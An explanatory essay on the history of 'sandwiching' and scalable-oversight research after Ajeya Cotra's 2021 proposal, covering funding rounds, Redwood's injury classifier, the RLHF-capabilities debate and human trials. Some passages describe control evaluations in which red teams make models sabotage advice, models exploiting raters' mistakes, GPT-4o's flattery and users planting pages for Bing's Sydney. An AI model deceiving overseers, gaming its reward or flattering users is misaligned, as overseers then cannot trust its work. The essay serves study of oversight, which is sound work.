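Open Philanthropy announced the results as a single award dated April 2022, but the published totals differ. The earliest version of Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* gives about $14.5 million, which Open Philanthropy later raised to $15.7 million. A page with the same title on the website of Good Ventures, the foundation that has supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, gives $16.6 million.

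| Version | Total | Recipients named | Changes to the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $14,459,002 | 24 | |
| Updated March 2024 | $15,700,072 | 23 | Added Surya Ganguli, Daniel Kang and David Krueger; removed Monte MacDiarmid, James Payor, Gabriel Recchia and Kevin Wang |
| Updated May 2025 | $16,604,737 | 24 | Added Yonatan Belinkov |

Open Philanthropy most likely added later grants to the original award. New names appeared with both increases, and the second increase, of $904,665, is about the size of one grant under the call's $1 million limit. But no version gives individual amounts, so some of the added money could have gone to people already on the list. The four people removed in 2024 were the only ones listed without an institution. Open Philanthropy may have removed them because it changed how it lists individuals. The total rose when they were removed, and their removal doesn't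 show that anyone lost a grant.

If the 2022 list is complete, the grants averaged about $600,000. Seven of the 24 recipients came under the direction on human feedback:

- Yoav Artzi of Cornell University
- Samuel Bowman of New York University
- Greg Durrett of the University of Texas at Austin
- Faramarz Fekri of the Georgia Institute of Technology
- Mohit Iyyer of the University of Massachusetts, Amherst
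- Gabriel Recchia, with no institution given
- Victor Veitch of the University of Chicago

Kang, of the University of Illinois, joined this group in the 2024 version. The truthful and honest AI group also had seven recipients in 2022, and the group for measuring and forecasting risks had two. Krueger, who had defended small experiments with toy models in the comments on Cotra's post, was listed under truthful and honest AI in 2024.

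Bowman and Recchia later took part in trials of sandwiching, which is the clearest link between the grants and the experiment Cotra had proposed. But their participation is weak evidence of what the grants funded. For example, Bowman and Hyun's 2022 trial was Anthropic research, so a grant connected with Bowman's university post did not necessarily pay for it. Open Philanthropy's lists include each recipient's name and research direction, but no project title or amount.

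The round eased one of the bottlenecks Cotra had described in March, the shortage of places to do this work. Most of the recipients were university researchers, who can hire and train students. But the round was much smaller than she had hoped. She wanted this work to get at least 1% of all effort on AI, which by her estimates meant hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The initial total comes to about $7 million a year if every project ran for two years, and only part of that went to human feedback.

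### Work that was already under way

People linked several other projects to Cotra's proposal, but most of them had begun before she published it. For example, the OpenAI commenter who welcomed her post was describing research that the company had already started.

Ought was in a similar position. Its commenter explained that staff studied how researchers work, then looked for parts of the process that Elicit, its research assistant, could take over. They had to make GPT-3, a general-purpose model, useful in specialised fields such as AI policy. They also had to use researchers' feedback to improve results, within a single session and across the product. This work had the fuzzy task, human feedback and useful result that Cotra wanted. It is less like sandwiching, because the people giving feedback are researchers, who presumably understand their own field. Another commenter had the impression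 that Ought was founded to test the assumption behind HCH, that many people thinking briefly can match one person thinking for a long time.

Cotra named one project that researchers outside the companies could soon try, a benchmark later called BASALT that people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley were developing. In it, AI systems learn tasks in the video game Minecraft from human feedback. She suggested that readers attempt the tasks once the benchmark came out, and mentioned that Shah was developing a related one. Her post can't have prompted BASALT, which was already in development when she wrote. BASALT resembles her proposal in its use of human feedback, but Minecraft is an odd fit for her March criteria, because she leaned towards language models and other generative models over game-playing systems.

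### Redwood Research's injury project

Redwood Research had closer personal ties to Cotra's circle. In October 2021 Redwood described itself on the Effective Altruism Forum as an applied alignment laboratory with ten staff, and Christiano and Karnofsky sat on its board. The post *Redwood Research's current project* thanks Christiano for suggesting a project along these lines and Cotra for particularly useful advice, but it doesn't credit her March post with the idea.

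The researchers wanted a language model that continues fan fiction without ever describing anyone getting injured, and writes as well as it did before. They trained a classifier to judge whether a continuation contains an injury, which could then supply the reward for training the language model. The classifier had to be extremely reliable for this to work, so they used adversarial training, in which people search for passages that the classifier gets wrong and researchers retrain it on those passages.

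Searching by hand is slow, so Redwood built software tools to help. With them, contractors found a passage that fooled the original classifier about every 13 minutes, at a cost of about $8 per passage. Redwood first presented this as roughly a thousand times cheaper than checking random samples. A reader objected that contractors without the tools would also do far better than random sampling. When Redwood made that comparison, contractors seemed to find mild failures about twice as fast with the tools, and the researchers' impression was that the tools helped more with serious ones. A doubling is still useful, but the correction shows why claims to have improved human judgment need a sensible baseline.

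In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, dmz (2022) reported that Redwood had fallen well short of its target. Adversarial training neither lowered the failure rate on random samples nor eliminated the most egregious failures. Redwood did not take this as proof that the approach fails, because poor choices in training could explain the result. Its researchers thought they had learned from the project but had made much less progress on alignment than they had hoped.

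Even complete success would not have answered Cotra's main question. Almost anyone can tell whether a character in a story has been stabbed, so the raters were at least as able as the model in every important way. The difficulty was getting the failure rate close to zero, which made this the kind of reliability work that Cotra had ranked slightly lower in March.

### The 2025 call

Open Philanthropy later offered much more funding in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, and applicants had until 15 April 2025 to send a first 300-word outline. The call listed 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy marked eight as favourites and said it would be more selective in three others, including conceptual research on the risks of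 powerful AI. It also cautioned that the list favoured topics its evaluators already knew and did not rank research by importance.

None of the 21 areas is simply about helping non-experts supervise expert tasks. The nearest is "reward hacking of human oversight", where a model earns high ratings by exploiting its raters' mistakes. This area was neither a favourite nor a high-bar topic. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to the areas, limits it to cases where human ratings differ in important ways from a more trustworthy standard, which a sandwiching experiment would supply. The suggested projects include new ways to correct raters' mistakes, provided they still work when a model is under pressure to get around them.

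Control evaluations, one of the favourites, also centred on this kind of pressure. A "blue team" designs a system for getting useful work out of AI models without being sabotaged, and a "red team" makes the models attempt sabotage. Open Philanthropy particularly wanted such tests of scalable oversight methods, including debate. In a test on health advice, the red team could have a model give sound advice nearly all the time but occasionally recommend a dangerous dose. The blue team would have to catch the bad doses with whatever help it had given the laypeople.

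A method might close most of the gap between laypeople and doctors on ordinary answers and still fail this test, because ordinary answers contain few deliberately hidden errors. The red team therefore addresses part of Yudkowsky's complaint that success on a weak model depends on conditions that may not hold for a stronger one. It can imitate a model trying to deceive its overseers, but only as skilfully as the red team and its models can manage. Open Philanthropy wrote that it was far from confident that any existing safety technique would keep working far beyond human ability.

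The guide is still online under the organisation's new name, Coefficient Giving, with an editor's note that some of its content may be out of date.

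## The objection that this was capabilities work, and what happened next

Open Philanthropy paid for this research to make AI safer, but a model that gives better advice is also a better product. People who worry about AI risk use "capabilities" for work that makes AI systems more powerful or useful, and many of them would rather slow it down. Some feared that Cotra's proposal was capabilities work presented as safety research. She had expected this objection and answered several versions of it in her post. OpenAI's later use of RLHF to help turn its GPT-3 models into ChatGPT was a large-scale test of the concern.

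### Work that a company would pay for

Cotra was telling people to make AI models as useful as they could, and better than humans where possible. To a suspicious reader, this sounded like advice that someone interested only in money would also give. Even if her reasoning was sound, the work might attract many people who didn't care about its purpose. Hubinger's fear of useless product engineering came from the same overlap between her advice and commercial interests.

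Cotra agreed that her proposal overlapped with capabilities work but thought her restrictions would distinguish the two. The cheapest way for a company to get better answers is often to train a bigger model, which her projects were not allowed to do. Companies also look for the easiest tasks they can sell. Those might be tasks where imitating people is good enough, or where a program can check the result, such as whether a robot's arm ended up in the right place. Her researchers were supposed to look for tasks where neither method works. Sandwiching is a clear example of the difference, since no business with doctors on its staff would choose to train a medical model on feedback from laypeople.

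Cotra also wanted methods that work across subjects and on much larger models. Self-driving car companies hard-code a lot of what they know about driving, and their object-recognition networks only have to be big enough for that job, so they have little reason to ask whether their techniques would work on a network 100 times bigger. As an informal test, she suggested asking whether someone who understands machine learning deeply would think it was cool that the researchers had got the model to do what it did. She thought most commercial projects would fail this test because they work hard to reach an outcome that nobody doubted much.

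These differences concern how researchers choose their projects, so they address the suspicion about motives fairly well, but the worry about effects less well. If somebody found a general way to get expert-quality supervision from laypeople, companies could use it to save on doctors, lawyers and programmers. It would probably be worth more to them than any method that works only for medicine.

### Whether companies would do it anyway

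Another objection was that companies wanted useful AI enough to do this work without help from people worried about catastrophe. Cotra replied that nearly all the commercial money was going into narrow applications, such as self-driving cars, or into scaling general models. She guessed that all work involving human demonstrations and feedback received at most hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that little of that work aimed to go beyond what people can judge.

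Her example was the summarisation project, which Christiano had led because he was worried about long-term risk. She thought it reasonably likely that without him nobody would have published anything of similar scale and quality for another year or so.

Cotra also cared who did the work. An engineer who uses human feedback to improve Facebook's news feed might learn many of the same techniques, but he is unlikely to keep looking for ways to make the task more like the long-term problem, or to ask theorists what he is missing. She hoped that people who would do both could enter the field early and set its standards, such as expecting methods to be general.

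A reader of Ajeya Cotra's 2022 argument about AI takeover suggested that safety researchers leave RLHF to capabilities researchers, who have to work it out anyway to sell their products, and study the problems it doesn't solve. This is appealing if companies would soon have developed RLHF on their own, but less so if safety researchers would have had to wait years to study those problems in a real system.

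Cotra's example also supports the objection. If Christiano brought good research on human feedback forward by a year, he may also have brought forward what companies went on to do with it. The more neglected the work was, the more responsible its pioneers are for the commercial consequences.

### A hundred dollars for every dollar

Alignment researchers who never train a bigger model can still show investors that existing models are more valuable than they look, and the investors may then pay for bigger ones. Cotra found this worry more serious than the common one about discussing when advanced AI might arrive, because exciting demonstrations attract money much more readily than written arguments do. She became somewhat less enthusiastic about her proposal, largely out of deference to people who were more worried than she was. The worry also conflicts with one of her reasons for the work,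 that conventionally impressive results would give people concerned about AI risk more influence.

Her main reply was a piece of arithmetic. Tens of billions of dollars a year were going into AI as a whole, about 100 times as much as into the kind of alignment work she was proposing. Write A for annual spending on AI and E for annual spending on this alignment work. One more dollar of alignment work increases E by a fraction 1/E. If that dollar also draws k dollars of investment into AI generally, it increases A by a fraction k/A. The two fractions are equal when

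k / A = 1 / E, which gives k = A / E ≈ 100.

If AI spending is roughly $30 billion and alignment spending is roughly $300 million, an extra $3 million increases the alignment work by 1%. To increase AI spending by 1%, that $3 million would have to lead investors to add another $300 million.

Cotra didn't rule this out but thought it unlikely. Investors were already excited, AI companies were already trying hard to excite them further, and few people get a hundredfold return on their spending even when they aim for it. Researchers following her proposal would partly replace others who would have done similar work for profit. They could also be careful about publicity, and might divert some money from building larger models to fine-tuning existing ones. She added that she wasn't fully convinced that faster AI progress would be bad overall.

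The break-even figure depends on the value judgment that 1% more alignment work exactly compensates for 1% more investment in AI. Someone who thinks the extra investment does twice as much harm as the extra alignment work does good should start worrying at $50.

The calculation also treats all AI spending as alike. One commenter, crediting the point to Justin Shovelain, said that alignment researchers' work may be closer to advanced AI than ordinary commercial or academic research is. If only a tenth of the $30 billion goes to work that brings advanced AI nearer, A is $3 billion and the break-even figure falls to $10. The commenter still favoured Cotra's proposal on balance. Cotra replied that she doubted her community chose projects so well that they beat industry even at industry's own goals. She expected work designed to help with alignment to be worse, on average, at advancing capabilities.

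That is a sensible default, but the occasional huge success may matter more than the average. Ben Pace, who helps run the forum, raised this when he curated the post, or selected it for more readers to see. He was scared of all recommendations for interesting uses of machine learning, because any such work can advance capabilities, researchers may not notice when theirs does, and nobody can take a discovery back. A researcher might also prove so good at making models useful that a company hires her to work on its largest ones. Cotra's arithmetic did not persuade him, because he thought people concerned about AI risk had previously had effects 100 times larger than their numbers would suggest. He curated the post anyway and called it "one of the relatively least terrifying things".

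### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

Some members of Christiano's team at OpenAI had moved on from summarizing text to applying the same methods in products, an effort that Ryan Lowe came to lead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the resulting family of models, called InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rank the models' outputs, mostly on requests like those OpenAI's customers were sending.

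The labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times bigger. When Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 with an InstructGPT model of the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

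InstructGPT is consistent with Cotra's rule against making models bigger, but it is also the best evidence for the objection she was answering. OpenAI had made a much more attractive product for a small fraction of what the original model cost. It could also fine-tune every larger model it trained, making each one worth more, so it did not have to choose between fine-tuning and scaling. Cotra's hope that fine-tuning would draw money away from scaling therefore looks weak.

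InstructGPT is a less informative test of her main idea because the contractors' preferences were the main standard of success. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether anyone had supervised a model beyond the contractors' own ability.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, as a free website where anyone could talk to a model trained in a similar way. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, Reuters reported. About 13 million people visited it each day that month, more than twice as many as in December. The UBS analysts could not recall a consumer internet application growing faster.

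### Christiano's defence

In January 2023, two months after the launch, Christiano defended his 2017–2020 work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He had always expected plain RLHF to run into trouble, because the consequences of a model's actions are hard to judge and a treacherous turn might come too fast to correct. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to took no interest in those problems because they thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical for more mundane reasons. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people could study how it fails and build better versions. Debate and recursive reward modelling, for example, both rely on learning a reward from an expensive overseer.

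This is also an argument against the proposal to leave RLHF to the companies. A researcher who says "we could do RLHF, but it wouldn't fix this other problem" will convince few people if nobody has tried RLHF or seen the other problem.

Christiano thought RLHF had little commercial effect. It was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", he wrote, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and companies had cruder fixes for the obvious faults. He thought companies would have adopted RLHF by the time it mattered more. Holding back useful methods to slow AI down, he argued, was like lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that people would hate taxes more.

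He also argued that such a delay could backfire, because if nobody makes models useful, people will underestimate them for longer and then catch up abruptly. He preferred a world where training the first transformative system costs $10 billion to one where it costs $1 billion, presumably because already-high spending has less room to jump. One commenter replied that it would be better still if everyone then agreed not to rush.

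In a footnote he added later, Christiano made a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had placed him among the top 100 people accelerating AI progress, but not the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of three years is about three days.

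### How much of ChatGPT was RLHF

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed this at length in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also thought ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and that its effect was like investing another $10 billion or so in capabilities research. He attributed most of that effect to RLHF. He complained that some people had told him their work on RLHF wouldn't help much commercially and that nobody else was likely to do it.

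Christiano attributed most of ChatGPT's impact to other causes. OpenAI had built it for ordinary users instead of software developers and made it easy to try. The public also hadn't noticed how good language models had become, but he thought people would have found out anyway, probably when GPT-4 was released. He expected that a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

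If Habryka was right, RLHF exceeded Cotra's threshold. Half of $10 billion is $5 billion, so at 100 to 1 the research would have had to cost at least $50 million to stay below it. It probably cost much less, since it used about 40 contractors and a small fraction of GPT-3's computing budget, though researchers' salaries would add to the total. If RLHF deserves only 5% of the credit, its share is $500 million, and the research would have exceeded the threshold only if it cost less than $5 million. Both calculations overstate the effect to the extent that investors would have spent the money a little later anyway.

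Comparing two versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in 2022 might have settled how much credit RLHF deserves. OpenAI trained the earlier version to imitate outputs that people had rated highly, and the later one with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano saw only modest differences between them. But one commenter who had tried the earlier version in conversation found ChatGPT clearly better, and others pointed out that OpenAI might have changed the training data between versions.

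The other comparison was with Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which became notorious for hostile replies. Another writer had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF. Based on that guess, Habryka said Sydney showed what the next best method produces, and that the result was not commercially viable. A commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. It could also search the web, so users could plant pages for it to find, which makes it hard to compare with ChatGPT.

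They came closer to agreeing on the total. Habryka guessed that the world was investing between $200 billion and $500 billion a year in AI, very broadly defined. Christiano said he would probably accept that ChatGPT had added 2% to 5% to that. He estimated that holding back the release would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at advanced AI than most AI investment and had started a race between large companies that he considered careless.

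Another commenter thought Habryka's investment figures were far too high and guessed that the major companies would together spend about $50 billion on AI in 2023. An extra $10 billion would be a 20% increase on that base. All these figures are guesses by forum commenters, and nobody can know what would have happened if ChatGPT had not been released in 2022.

Someone else put the problem to Christiano as a dilemma. If companies would have developed RLHF anyway, his work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing capabilities. He rejected both halves. He said the main effect of most science and engineering is to make things happen sooner, so work that was bound to happen can still matter. He also said that any harm from advancing capabilities has to be weighed against any benefits of the work.

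He raised the most damaging point in the discussion himself. He had expected debate and decomposition to start working in interesting ways on one of OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models, but his estimate of the model size needed was too low by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up work that was supposed to justify RLHF didn't work well even on GPT-3. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for companies to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on methods suited to smaller models. He called this the most compelling argument against his work having had much impact. In 2021, Cotra had similarly guessed that the more ambitious projects might become possible within a couple of years.

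### The boom that lasted

In 2021 Cotra expected the AI investment boom to continue for several more years, and it has. In *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that the four companies planned to spend 77% more than the $410 billion of the year before. This is capital spending, much of it on data centres, so it isn't directly comparable to her figure of tens of billions for AI as a whole, but the upward trend is clear enough. She also expected AI spending to outgrow spending on alignment, at least in the short term. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for safety research offered about $40 million.

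The boom's persistence doesn't show that it would have come whatever alignment researchers did, because someone like Habryka would also expect a lasting boom if RLHF helped to cause it. If A has grown much faster than E, the break-even figure is now well above $100, which makes the objection look weaker than it did in 2021. However, k has probably grown too, because a technique that makes every model a little more useful attracts more money when there are more models and more customers.

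### What companies still had little reason to do

Companies did adopt RLHF, as the objectors predicted, and it became a standard final stage of training language models. But Cotra's claim about neglect was narrower. She had said there was less commercial appeal in going beyond human feedback to help people supervise models on tasks where they can't judge the answers by themselves. For example, training a chatbot on users' opinions of its recipes is RLHF, but Cotra was asking for work that would help those users judge its chemotherapy advice as accurately as an oncologist would.

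Her narrower claim still looked right in 2023. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes a field in which barely anyone was working on the core difficulty of supervising superhuman models. Many researchers were doing theory with little connection to real models. Most of the others were either hoping that loosely related work would help, or using techniques that might work for a while but would predictably fail on superhuman systems. The work Christiano most wanted to see likewise included training models to answer correctly where overseers can't easily judge the result and there is no other feedback to train on.

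Evidence from 2025 suggests that companies had found a profitable way around the problem. *DeepSeek-R1*, published that January by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, described a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can compare the final answer with the correct one or run the code on tests. The researchers avoided learned reward models in that part of the training because the model being trained can exploit a reward model's errors. For open-ended requests, they used reward models based on human preferences. Cotra had predicted that people seeking profit would look for tasks with automatic signals. A model trained this way can outdo its makers at mathematics, as AlphaGo Zero did at Go, without anyone learning to supervise it on a fuzzy task.

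Companies also still had trouble with plain human feedback. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. It believed this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Those users were non-expert overseers working without help, and some evidently rewarded the model for agreeing with them.

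Neither case shows that companies ignore the harder problem. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published experiments on it by the end of 2023, but outsiders can't tell from a research paper how a company trains the models it sells. Companies disclose too little for outsiders to know how often they give raters the kind of help Cotra described, or whether they check the results against experts who took no part in the training.

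AI companies' incentives may be changing. As models take on longer work for paying customers, a company that can't judge the work can't easily improve it, and there may be no automatic test to use instead. If so, the harder kind of supervision will become less neglected and more like capabilities work. *A rocket interpretability analogy*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that alignment researchers would be as enthusiastic if they saw themselves as building tools for AI companies to make better products. The post is about interpretability and obedience, but the same doubt applies at least as well to a method that gets expert work from a model without paying any experts.

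## Trials with people who lack the expertise, 2021 to 2026

In November 2022, 20 months after Cotra's post, Bowman and colleagues still described sandwiching as untested. They then reported a small trial at Anthropic in which people used a chatbot to answer difficult questions. Other researchers have tried parts of the idea with law, medicine, database queries and whole books. People often did better with a model's help, but it is harder to show that they were supervising the model and not just copying it.

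### Ten people and a chatbot

Bowman and colleagues hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, and assigned five to each of two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set came from MMLU, a benchmark that draws largely on practice exams for students and professionals. Many of its questions require specialised knowledge that most people lack. The other set came from QuALITY, a benchmark that tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long. College-educated adults can answer these questions after reading the story, so the researchers made them hard by allowing only five minutes.

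The chatbot was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. Participants could ask it anything, and could restart the conversation so that it no longer had access to its earlier replies. Each participant answered 100 questions with the chatbot and then 100 others without it.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, timed |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
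| Model alone, with the best automatic prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The help closed about 55% of the gap between unaided participants and the expert estimate on MMLU, and about 63% on QuALITY. These percentages are rough because the expert figures are. The 90% expert figure for MMLU is the benchmark creators' guess at what a committee of experts would score, and the QuALITY figure comes from people who had no time limit.

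Participants worked out several ways to question the model. On MMLU, they asked it for individual facts and definitions before mentioning the question. One participant said this kept them from being primed to believe a false answer. Participants also presented each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation in between to expose inconsistent replies. On QuALITY, they asked the model for quotations and searched the story for them. They learned to trust the model on facts but distrust it on arithmetic and long chains of reasoning.

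The trial was easier than real sandwiching in a few ways. The researchers never retrained the model, and they used an answer key instead of experts. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, so participants could learn which strategies worked. This feedback wouldn't be available when supervising a model on questions without known answers. It seems to have made little difference, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

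Bowman and colleagues also excluded one participant from each group. Those two had scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY without help, well above the model. Excluding them is reasonable in a test meant for non-experts, but it makes the average benefit look larger because they were the people the model was least likely to help.

The participants' confidence is more worrying than any of this, because sandwiching is supposed to give people justified confidence in a model's work. With the model's help, their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, more than their accuracy did. On 84 of the MMLU questions, the combined vote had the maximum confidence of 99%, but it was right on only 81% of them. The researchers wrote that their method was not good enough for high-stakes use.

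### Copying the model at the right moments

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggested that the MMLU gains may have come from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer on the rest. They reanalysed the original data, which Bowman had shared with them, and found that participants were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the model. The same pattern appeared in a replication. If skilful questioning had produced the gains, longer conversations should have helped. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people presumably talk longer about harder questions.

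Participants could have scored about 76% on MMLU by keeping the answers they knew and copying the model on the rest, close to the 75.4% they actually scored. This rough estimate assumes that they either knew an answer or guessed among the four options. On that assumption, their unaided score of 57.2% implies that they knew about 43% of the answers, leaving 57% on which to copy the model, which was right on 57.2% of those.

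The close match is partly luck. The model was probably weaker on questions that people found hard, so copying it would have helped less than calculated. Still, people could have made most of the gain without judging any of the model's arguments. The same calculation for QuALITY gives about 72%, several points below the 76.8% people achieved, perhaps because they could check the model's quotations against the story.

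The strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't. As models learn more, people will have fewer answers of their own to add, and eventually they will only copy the model's answers. Recchia and colleagues therefore ran two trials, with funding from Open Philanthropy, on subjects that participants were unlikely to know anything about.

In the first, 192 people from the recruitment site Prolific each answered four questions, each with two options. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants gave a first answer, talked to one of OpenAI's models (the paper is inconsistent about which) and then answered again. The researchers gave participants the questioning strategies that Bowman's participants had found useful and told them the model was usually but not always correct. They arranged the questions so that the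 model got exactly three of each person's four right when asked directly. Half the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each option.

Accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%. That is a real improvement in Cotra's terms, but people could have scored 75% by accepting every answer the model gave when asked directly. The share of the gap closed would not show this, because a participant who copied every answer would score higher on that measure than the participants who thought for themselves. So researchers also need to compare the results of a sandwiching trial with those of plain copying.

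People who read both arguments scored 73% overall, not significantly better than the 69% scored by those who didn't. However, the arguments helped on questions where the model's direct answer was wrong, which matter most for supervision. Every participant had one such question, and 72 of the 192 got it right. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the model had supported the correct answer during the conversation, so the participant only had to agree. In 40, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself or had worked out the answer by approaching the question in different ways. The researchers warned that these methods would fail against a model whose mistakes were consistent with one another, or one that was good at deceiving people.

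They also tested whether a model could learn from good questioners. They gave GPT-3.5 a sample conversation from each participant and told it to imitate that person's strategy on 72 new questions. The model normally got 75% of these right, and its best result with a sample conversation was 84.9%, just short of the ten-point gain that would have earned the participant a bonus. That participant's conversations were unusually long, so the improvement may have come from giving the model more steps to reason.

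### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in the first trial spent about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up. For the second, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in Britain, who answered 48 questions each over several weeks and earned at least $840 for completing them all. For each question, participants made a first guess, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a GPT-4-generated list of points to check.

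In one question, participants had to choose the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The translations differed by one word. According to GPT-4, one word meant "cry" and the other meant "scream", and its list for participants included looking up both, which someone who knew no Lojban could do with a dictionary.

The lists didn't help. People who received them answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for people who didn't. In the first wave of the trial, the lists seemed to make people slightly worse. That effect disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid an extra $15 for each correct answer and changed the instructions. The quality of the lists may partly explain why they didn't help, since experts thought that only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

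Another ten people answered the questions using only web searches, without GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, and two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main trial. Ten people are too few to show that GPT-4's answers lowered anyone's score. But even though the researchers had designed the trial to give people a good chance of catching GPT-4's mistakes, on average its answers gave them no visible advantage over a search engine.

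Doing research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that this was confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements. For example, GPT-4 might correctly describe an organ and the usual operation on it but get the timing of one step wrong, when the question is about that timing. A participant who checks the anatomy will find it correct and trust GPT-4 more.

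This is a serious problem for sandwiching, because overseers will usually know, or be able to guess, the model's answer. Asking people to commit to an answer before they saw GPT-4's evidently did not prevent it, and neither did paying them for accuracy.

Cotra's design may also start at a disadvantage, because sandwiching deliberately pairs people with an AI that is better than they are. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments on people working with AI systems. The combination usually did better than either one alone when the people were better than the AI, but it usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The help that sandwiching gives people therefore has to be good enough to reverse that second result.

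More structured help might help people judge more accurately. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Michael and others found that people judged more accurately after a debate than after advice from a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Someone who always trusted that consultant would be right only half the time, so the consultant is a fairly weak baseline. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any method had helped people judge more accurately than they would by consulting a modern leading model that argued for its own answer.

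The medical questions in these two trials resemble Cotra's example of health advice more than anything else in this work does, but the resemblance is limited. Choosing between two given answers is easier than judging open-ended advice, where the model's worst mistake may be leaving something out.

### Non-programmers and database queries

People who could not program did much better at a version of Cotra's coding task. In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) used OpenAI's code-writing model Codex to propose several database queries for each question written in English. The queries were in SQL, a language for retrieving information from databases. Eleven university students who were not studying computer science and had never used SQL then picked out the correct query without reading any of the candidates.

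The method is easiest to see in one of the paper's examples. The request is to find the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. One candidate query makes a list of the first names of cat owners and another of the first names of dog owners, then returns every name that appears on both. This looks right, and even an expert could miss the mistake. A computer therefore searches for a small database on which the candidates give different results, such as this one:

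| Student | Pet |
|---|---|
| Alice Jones | Dog |
| Alice Smith | Cat |

The faulty query returns "Alice" because the name is on both lists, but a correct query returns nothing because neither of the two Alices has both pets. Anyone who understands the request can choose the right result, and that choice is evidence against the faulty query.

Students sometimes make mistakes, so Zhong and colleagues never rule out a query completely. They start with a probability for each candidate, based on how often Codex proposed it, and update it after each choice:

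new probability ∝ old probability × chance of the student's choice if that query were correct.

During the annotation they assumed that a student picks the right result 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random. If there are three options (the two results and "none of the above"), the right result has an 80% chance of being picked and each wrong one has 10%. Suppose the faulty query starts at 60% and the correct one at 40%. If a student picks the empty result, which the correct query returns, the faulty query's weight becomes 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and the correct one's becomes 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The correct query's probability is now 0.32 / 0.38, or about 84%. A second such answer would raise it to about 98%. They stopped asking the students questions once a query passed 90%, or after three questions.

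The help comes mostly from choosing the database. The likely queries have to return different results on it, and a person has to be able to take it in at a glance. The benchmark's sample databases held more than 33,000 records on average, while the ones students saw held about eight.

The students labelled 240 requests. Codex's most likely query was correct for 59% of them, and the query that resulted from the students' choices was correct for 75%. The database experts who originally wrote queries for the same requests also scored 75%. On the requests that the benchmark classes as hard, the students scored 73% and the experts 63%.

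With help, the students closed the whole gap between Codex and the experts, but the expert standard was unusually low. Zhong and colleagues corrected 61 of the 240 expert queries, with the agreement of the benchmark's corresponding author. One typical mistake was a query for the youngest person that returned only one name even if two people tied. This was partly deliberate, because short, plausible queries were easier for the weaker models of the time to learn. The researchers also judged the answers by their own method, which may have slightly favoured the students.

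Experts also contributed to the prompts. Each prompt to Codex included eight requests with expert-written queries for the same database, so although the students supplied no SQL, they chose among candidates that experts had helped to produce. They could choose only queries that Codex had proposed, and for 12% of the requests none of the candidates was correct. If all the candidates share a mistake, no database will distinguish them, and the mistake can go unnoticed unless somebody picks "none of the above".

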